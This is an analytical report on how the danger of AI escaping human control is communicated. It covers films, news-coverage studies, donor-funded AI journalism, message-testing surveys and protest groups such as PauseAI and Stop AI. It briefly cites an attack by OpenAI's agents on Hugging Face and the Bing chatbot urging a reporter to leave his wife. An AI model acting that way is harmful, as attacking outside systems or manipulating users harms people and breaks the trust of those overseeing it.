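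A film can matter more if someone powerful sees it. According to the Associated Press, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is an AI that has escaped control, at Camp David in 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said the film gave Biden more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. Reed also said Biden was already concerned, and officials had been working on the order for months, so the film deserves at most a little of the credit. Still, the case suggests that science fiction doesn't always make people take the dangers of AI less seriously.

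Online video is much cheaper than cinema. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to reduce risks such as those from AI, released a half-hour YouTube film that retold "AI 2027" with a presenter and tabletop models. It had several million views within months, so it appears to have reached more people than the original, though a view only means that somebody started the video. The film is also much easier to finish than "AI 2027", which is about as long as a short book.

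In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who both help to fund work on AI safety, tried to compare such channels by how many minutes people watched for each dollar spent. They adjusted the results using their own judgement of how influential the audience was and how faithfully the videos explained the danger. Their method is fairer than counting views because it accounts for how long people watch. However, the adjustments are subjective, and watch time doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds. Measuring that would require asking viewers what they thought before and after, preferably with a comparison group who watched something else.

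### How much news coverage is about losing control?

Three studies of newspapers and news sites give some idea of how often the press discussed AI dominance before most of these works appeared. The 7.24% that Allaham and colleagues found for existential risks in their 27-country study was a share of articles about harms from AI. Those roughly 1,180 articles made up just under 3% of the 42,853 articles mentioning AI that they started with.

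The share of articles that mentioned existential risks varied somewhat by region. It was among the highest in Europe (9.0%) and the Middle East, lower in North America (6.7%), and lowest in Africa. It also varied by the outlet's politics, at 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones, based on ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In Oceania the right-leaning share was 23.1%, but right-leaning outlets published so few of the articles there that a handful of stories could have produced that number.

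Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles about harms from AI in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six. These figures do not show how much of the coverage was about AI dominance, because the category includes systems that work badly as well as systems that might escape control.

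The second study does not independently confirm the first either, because the same three researchers took their articles from the same index of online news for the same period, January 2022 to October 2024, and again left out whatever they could not read for free. Its sorting was more reliable. The language model's labels for the harms in articles scored 0.90 out of 1 when checked against labels made by hand, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study, though the check used a sample of only 300.

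Within that broad category, the six-country study found that left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about AI's lack of ability, for instance that ChatGPT has no real moral compass and only crude guardrails. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities that could lead to mass harm, extinction or a loss of control over civilisation. The outlets people read could therefore have affected whether they thought AI was not good enough or might become too good. The contrast is rough because right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460.

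The researchers found politicised language in articles about misuse of AI and discrimination by AI, but not in articles about safety and failures, which is encouraging for advocates who want support from both parties. On misuse and discrimination, outlets on each side accused the other. Some on the right worried that the government would use AI to promote a left-wing agenda, while some on the left worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

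Swedish newspapers gave the subject more space, at least on their opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues searched articles from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it. Three researchers divided up the 74 and classified them by hand rather than with a language model. They judged that 11 (15%) argued mainly about long-term risks, 31 about short-term risks, and 32 about neither. "Long-term" meant hypothetical or existential, so some of the 11 may not have concerned AI dominance. One of them was plainly about dominance and accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

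Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles about the long-term danger, people from companies wrote one, and the two groups wrote two together. No politician or anyone from a campaigning group or charity wrote any. None of the academics was a computer scientist, although computer scientists wrote more of the AI articles overall than people from any other discipline. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11, which suggests that in a country the size of Sweden, one persistent professor could account for over a third of the published argument about the long-term danger. Advocates elsewhere might find that encouraging, but the debate could shrink noticeably if that professor took up another subject.

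The three studies show that the press wrote little about extinction and loss of control in the two years after ChatGPT's release, despite many warnings in 2023. Allaham and colleagues concluded that journalists paid more attention to tangible harms than to what public figures said about superintelligence. The studies include no articles published after October 2024, so they can't show whether "AI 2027", the book or the documentary changed news coverage.

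### Who pays for reporting on AI?

Many news organisations can't afford an AI specialist, and reporters without training depend heavily on the people they write about. Dandurand and colleagues (cited in Bruinsma et al.) thought that mainstream journalists in Canada avoided controversies about AI and were in a weak position when dealing with technical experts. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, tries to solve this by training and paying reporters.

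According to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page, fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism from June, meet for a week in August, and work as reporters at a news organisation from September to May. Both the centre and the newsrooms interview candidates. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, earn up to $135,000. *Time*, CBS News and MIT Technology Review have taken part.

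The centre also pays for individual stories and whole reporting teams. In June 2026 it offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for work on six subjects: the leading AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, AI in governments and armies, jobs, and China (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). None is specifically about AI dominance, though a reporter could write about it under several. That October the centre announced a larger programme of at least $10 million by the end of 2027, which can pay for new reporting teams (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) put the first grant at $480,000. It went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast for the American public broadcaster NPR by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the reporter whom the Bing chatbot had told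 to leave his wife.

The dispute is about the centre's funding. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter; Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker backed largely by Jaan Tallinn. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* put that fund's contribution at between $100,000 and $1 million.

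In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and that NBC had quietly added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI would not comment on its complaint.

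Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, replied that the centre keeps its funding strictly separate from what fellows write and never directs assignments or angles. He found it telling that OpenAI was attacking the reporting without addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving, a former executive editor of *Time*, said that her organisation is not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the publication's own editors. Even the Washington Examiner accepted that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

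These replies answer the charge that donors dictate stories, and neither Tani nor the Examiner gave an example of a donor doing so. They are weaker against the charge that donors decide which subjects get a reporter. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow started. A short-staffed newsroom with a donor-funded reporter covering AI will probably publish more about AI and less about something else. The donors would then have influenced the agenda even if every additional article was accurate and fair.

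The centre has itself described journalism as a way to influence policy. *applications for the 2026 tarbell fellowship are open* was an advertisement on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. It promised that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies to account. Many reporters hope their work will lead to better laws, but the quoted phrase is unfortunate for an organisation that wants readers to believe it has no agenda.

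Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy stories, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media was already so low. His employer, Semafor, had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement within weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked a specialist in non-profit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

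AI companies also pay news organisations. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) described a programme about as large as the Tarbell Center's new one, beginning with five American local news organisations. The Lenfest Institute (2025), a charity that supports local journalism, later added five more, including the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The money pays for newsrooms to use AI, for example to attract subscribers or sort tips from the public, not to report on it. But an editor whose budget depends partly on OpenAI has a reason to be careful when covering the company. *Time* and Vox Media have hosted Tarbell fellows and also signed content agreements with OpenAI.

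Requiring newsrooms to disclose outside funding is more practical than barring those that accept it from covering AI, which might leave few to do so. NBC fell short on disclosure. A sentence at the top of the original article would have told readers that one of the reporter's funders appeared in the story, and it would have given OpenAI less reason to complain.

The case for the fellowships would also be stronger with evidence of how they affect readers. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism reports on its donations page that it has supported more than 50 journalists and that 42% of former fellows have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. These figures don't measure what the public learned, but they do matter for independence, because a fellow whom a publication hires no longer needs the donors. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the newsletter Understanding AI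 told subscribers that their subscriptions would now pay the salary of its reporter Kai Williams, whom the Tarbell Center had supported until that week.

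## Which messages persuade people, and which move them to act?

A message may change a belief, such as how likely someone thinks it is that AI will cause human extinction. It may change a policy preference, such as whether they want the government to test new AI models. Or it may make them willing to act, for instance by signing a petition or going to a meeting. One change doesn't guarantee another. Someone may leave a talk convinced that AI will probably kill everyone, but do nothing because they think nobody can stop it. Surveys also measure only the willingness to act that people report, and promising to write to a senator takes little effort.

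### Do arguments change beliefs?

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll, and described the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate. One of the eleven was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music.

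In the main poll, 65% of people kept their original estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier poll of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument in that poll, and when it removed them, estimates rose overall. The sample was very small, but the result should worry campaigners, because people outside a survey usually hear the other side.

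The decoy is also a problem, because participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments even though it was among the worst at raising estimates. Some of the change in estimates after the real arguments was therefore probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't remember exactly where they had first set it. AI Impacts called the exercise "small and scrappy" and did not check the data carefully for errors. The 500 participants were split among the eleven arguments, so each argument had only about 45 readers.

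The ranking of the arguments is therefore only suggestive. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although open letters depend on it. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and one reader of the results plausibly suggested that someone who had just answered 20% could reasonably lower their estimate after seeing it. A statement that gives no number, like the one-sentence warning of 2023, wouldn't have this problem. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. They did better than arguments about AI as a second species or as a competent agent with the wrong goals, which are closer to what de Garis described.

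Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a far larger effect in *Effective AI Outreach*. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. Reading the text and answering his questions took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson's method explains much of the difference. He had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's views beforehand. He asked people directly whether the text had affected them, and offered three answer options for being more concerned but only one for being less concerned. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives. The differences between the four texts were also small enough to be chance, so the top score for a story about gradually losing control of AI is weak evidence that such a story would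 help a campaign about AI dominance.

People who spend an hour on the subject might change their views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

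The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range.

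How much people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before. Newcomers moved most, as one would expect, since the others had already had a chance to take the arguments into account. But before the event, familiarity with the arguments had no clear connection with how worried people were, as measured by their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections. The evidence for this is weak, since only ten people called themselves experts and only two of them changed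 their answer.

The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the true effect was smaller. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results.

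### Which messages make people want to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 members of the American public, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025. It studied motivation rather than belief, testing which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

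The study used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message highly. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times with different sets. Each message's score was based on these choices.

Of the six themes, jobs came first on average. Messages about children also did very well, and all three had similar scores, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it was only fourth.

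Each theme had three messages, so one badly chosen message could lower its average. That happened to mental health, because respondents disliked a message in which somebody complained about an AI therapist. The result for existential risk looks more robust, since it held across so many groups, but Trippenbach and colleagues say they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

They offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The first is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who think about death cling to their existing views. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, could not reproduce one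 of the theory's best-known effects. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The third explanation fits somewhat better, because nearly everyone can connect messages about jobs or children to their own experience.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group that saw no message. Its results rank the 18 messages against each other, but they don't show whether the jobs messages would make people act or whether the extinction messages would have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not observe anyone signing or writing anything. In focus groups, they found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message about AI and jobs could therefore lead a worker to sign up for an evening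 course without putting any pressure on legislators.

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found a similar result in Britain. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults and measured their willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction was the least mobilising harm, scoring 14 out of 100. Two teams in different countries, using different methods, both ranked extinction last, which makes it much less likely that Trippenbach and colleagues simply wrote three poor messages about it.

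Social Change Lab's trial still measured only willingness to act. In a funding proposal for experiments of this kind, published on Manifund as *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the lab described a "mobilization gap", meaning that campaigners cannot turn widespread concern into participation. It planned to look at actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaigning group, as well as intentions. It also warned that a message that works in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

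The LSE, a London university, describes a trial in which researchers and the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion showed randomly selected adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The adverts invited people to register their interest in a local talk, so the researchers could compare how many people responded to each one. Registering is a small step, but it is closer to real behaviour than telling a pollster you might go, because it takes more effort. Groups that warn about AI dominance could run the same test with their own adverts.

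Agreement with a message is an especially poor guide to whether it will move people to act. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the two statements about AI with the highest net agreement among American voters portrayed it as a project against ordinary people, working to "install a rich and powerful elite". Yet inequality was among the weaker themes when Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. The two studies used different wording and samples, so the comparison is loose. But a voter can agree that the rich will gain from AI, as they have gained from much else, and see no reason to do anything about it today.

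### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

If jobs and children motivate people and extinction does not, a campaigner who worries about extinction could start with jobs and children and lead up to extinction. Engagious, an American research company, tried this in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like and dislike.

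Engagious recommends a script in four parts:

1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others to AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as federal safety tests, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

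The second part was a late addition. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which again suggests that part of the public gives little weight to the authority of the people building AI. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

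This idea is useful because the incident actually happened, but the evidence for the idea is thin. Engagious published no scores and did not say how many people took part. It also changed more than one thing between the rounds. In August it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have contributed. Engagious had also expected from the start that it would need to begin with current problems, and it reports no comparison with a script that began with catastrophe, so the order of the four parts remains a plausible guess.

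Engagious did not name a client or funder in its summary. It tested a script it called "pro-safety" against a "techno-optimistic" one, whose arguments it judged weak. Participants did not believe, for example, that AI would bring miraculous gains in health and food production or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. If a client who favours regulation paid for both scripts, the optimistic one may have been weaker than one the AI industry could have produced.

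In the first round, participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures included tighter export controls on AI chips, letting states pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and giving citizens more say over data centres. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. So an advocate who only wants safety tests may not need to convince anyone that AI could take over. But none of the six measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, and voters who support them to protect their jobs or their children may see no reason to go further.

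Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a scandal over chatbots and suicide can produce laws requiring independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against larger dangers. Alliances built on jobs and child safety rely on the same theory. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could equally stall at parental controls or content warnings. Their survey can't show which is more likely, because it measured how people react to messages, not what legislators do afterwards.

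### Why a message can persuade and still not mobilise

The Harvard survey and the message rankings can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. People became more worried after Soares talked about extinction, while Americans in the other survey found extinction the least motivating of six subjects.

The audiences were very different. People who spend an evening hearing why superintelligence would kill everyone are already interested, and more than nine in ten of those at Harvard thought the problem should be a global priority. They also heard an argument for about an hour, with objections and replies. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people who had not chosen the subject and who read short messages. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why a machine would want anything, why its makers couldn't simply switch it off and why this might happen soon.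 That is hard to do in a sentence, whereas "AI may take your job" needs no explanation.

The two teams also measured different things. Nobody asked the Harvard audience whether they would join a group or call their senator, so we don't know whether their higher estimate of the risk would have led them to act. Polling from autumn 2026 shows that people can believe a risk is real without making it a priority. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes polling by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, when a threat that serious would seem to belong near the top.

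It makes sense to use different messages for different purposes. A group looking for a few dozen committed volunteers can hold talks about extinction and expect the right people to turn up, but one that needs 50,000 signatures from people who have never thought about AI would probably do better talking about jobs or children.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and urged serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords similarly thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and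 must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it would not rule out catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much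 they would matter.

Headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which is evidence against the critics' claim as it applies to individuals. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In all groups of the third experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

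One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments give no good reason to expect that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, though it may distract some people a little in some circumstances.

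The participants answered right after reading five headlines, which is very different from following months of coverage. The researchers also didn't ask them to trade one concern off against another, so someone could rate bias and extinction eight out of ten each.

Institutions do have to make that choice. An editor who gives tomorrow's front page to a warning about extinction can't also give it to a man jailed because of a faulty facial recognition system. A parliamentary committee may devote two of its four hearings on AI to losing control, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. All this can happen even if readers and voters remain as worried about present harms as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count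 against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but says that they leave open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

To test the institutional version, researchers would have to study newsrooms and legislatures. They could count how many hearings, reporters or grants went to present harms before and after a surge of warnings about extinction, and compare this with a country or newspaper that had no such surge. Existential risks made up so little of the coverage Allaham and colleagues studied that they can hardly have crowded out everything else in the press. But those studies can't show what editors would have published otherwise, and existential risks could still have had a large influence on one summit or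 ministry despite getting little coverage.

Experiments on the public can also miss messages that persuade legislators, which matters to people who want extinction on the agenda. Laws depend on a few hundred legislators, and a message that fails to persuade almost everyone else may convince one of them. A survey of 1,000 voters would be very unlikely to include a member of Congress, and if it did, it would count that member as just one person. Mowshowitz reports that Representative Greg Casar was persuaded directly by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the Harvard event.

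### What happens to 1,000 people who hear an argument

AI Impacts' main poll suggests that if a campaign presented an argument about AI's dangers to 1,000 Americans, about 200 would raise their estimate of the danger and 150 would lower it, a net gain of 50. In the Harvard audience, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them, equivalent to a net gain of about 258 in 1,000.

The table shows both groups through to election day. Only the second row comes from measurements, and the rates in the later rows are simple, fairly generous assumptions.

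| Step | Rate | General public | Harvard-style audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the argument | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raise their estimate of the danger (net) | Measured | 50 | 258 |
| Still hold the higher estimate on election day | Assumed: half | 25 | 129 |
| Still hold it after hearing opposing messages | Assumed: four-fifths | 20 | 103 |
| Vote | Assumed: half | 10 | 52 |
| Let the issue decide their vote | Assumed: one in ten | 1 | 5 |

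Assuming that half the effect lasts is probably too generous. When the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues tested television adverts in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, they found a strong effect on voters that soon disappeared. The four-fifths allowed for counterarguments may also be too high, because AI Impacts' participants mostly lowered their estimates when they saw counterarguments. Turnout of one half is close to that of recent midterm elections. The last rate is the most uncertain. It could easily be one in a hundred, and even one in ten makes a difference only where the candidates disagree about AI.

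At one vote per 1,000 people, a campaign that reaches a million people would gain about 1,000 votes. That could decide a very close House race but would matter little elsewhere. The Harvard column looks five times better, but a campaign couldn't easily find a million people willing to spend an evening hearing about the end of the world.

A campaign could improve these numbers by repeating its message or by waiting until shortly before the election. It might also care less about the net figure if it wants volunteers as well as votes. The 150 people who became less worried could cancel out votes, but they are unlikely to start a group in favour of AI dominance. If two of the 200 who became more worried went on to organise their neighbours, they could matter more than any result in the table. AI Impacts did not follow its participants to see whether any did. It also isn't clear how many of the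 200 had really changed their minds, since an argument about music seemed to work nearly as well as some of the real ones.

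## How have protest groups and coalitions tried to build political pressure?

Protest groups look for the few people in a thousand who are worried enough about AI to give up a Saturday. A politician can ignore a poll more easily than 20 constituents who ask for a meeting and come back the next month. But groups worried about AI dominance are small, so they have had to decide whether to ally with people who dislike AI for other reasons.

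### The main groups

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and it now has chapters in several countries. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI models until people can do it safely and under democratic control. The group welcomes anyone who supports this, whether they fear extinction, cyberattacks or damage to democracy. It avoids party politics and lets members use AI. Protesters promise to stay nonviolent and obey the law under PauseAI's code of conduct.

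PauseAI's British chapter costs only about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by its main organiser. In August 2025 the chapter published a letter in which more than 60 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety promises. That December it helped to organise a parliamentary debate and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a march it co-organised past technology companies' London offices, which it called the largest protest ever held solely about AI risks.

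According to the chapter, attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, and a future march of a million people could force the prime minister to open talks on a pause. Growing from 300 people to a million at that rate would take almost seven years, which is a long time for people who think extinction may be close. The plan therefore relies on a serious but survivable AI disaster to bring out the remaining marchers.

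The growth rate is also uncertain. About half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, so PauseAI's share was closer to 150. PauseAI UK marched again in November, when turnout would have been about 700 if it had doubled every seven months. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether turnout grew.

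Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban and is willing to break the law for it. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that police had arrested several members since 2024. Wynd Kaufmyn, who blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in February 2025, was the first to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified. The jury convicted her on all four charges, though the judge dismissed one. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days and expected to serve seven. About 20 people came to the group's press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

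Encode works through legislatures. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have let algorithms help decide who stayed in jail before trial. Encode later co-sponsored SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The rules it asks for would mostly let companies build more capable AI if they took precautions.

The newest group, Stop the AI Race, grew out of a hunger strike. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI did the same outside Anthropic in San Francisco. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind* reports that Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to halt frontier development altogether, while Trazzi asked DeepMind only to promise to stop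 releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause. Trazzi and another striker, Denys Sheremet, ended their protest after two and a half weeks for health reasons. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days without a reply from Dario Amodei.

Trazzi then organized marches around the same conditional demand. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that about 200 people marched in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety. Trazzi did not detail how a pause would work, which helped people with different views march together. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put attendance at the next march, on 11 July, at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put it at just over 200.

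Even a month of alarming news did not reliably bring people to protests. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people joined the rally outside the technology conference on the morning of Thursday 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a very large audience. The weekday timing probably reduced turnout.

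These protests address AI dominance much more clearly than most polls do. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes a November demonstration outside Anthropic where people carried signs against self-improving AI and chanted for human control. But the July marchers also complained about rents, lost jobs and the environment, so turnout reflects more than concern about dominance.

### Did the protests change anything?

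Nobody seems to have surveyed public opinion before and after an AI protest, or compared cities with and without one. A national poll would probably miss the effect, because almost everyone who hears about a 300-person march hears about it from the news.

PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the February march. This is good publicity for a group with a small budget, but nobody has checked whether readers learned why the marchers were afraid.

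The organisers also claim some influence over companies. The politicians wrote their letter partly because Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed to this, as may the *Time* article that made the lapse public or the institute's own requests. Trazzi counts his hunger strike as a success because Demis Hassabis, asked four months later whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, answered "I think so". That answer does not commit DeepMind to anything until its rivals agree, and Hassabis may have held the same view before the strike.

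### Do radicals help moderates?

Campaigners disagree about whether a group like Stop AI helps other groups. Some expect a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes a moderate one look reasonable. For example, a senator who would never meet people who chain a company's doors shut may be glad to meet Encode. Others expect the public to lump these groups together, so that a blockade makes everyone who worries about AI look irrational.

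Studies of other movements support both views. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 participants. The participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. They supported the moderate group more when the radical one used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. A radical demand alone did not have this effect. If the same is true for AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban might not.

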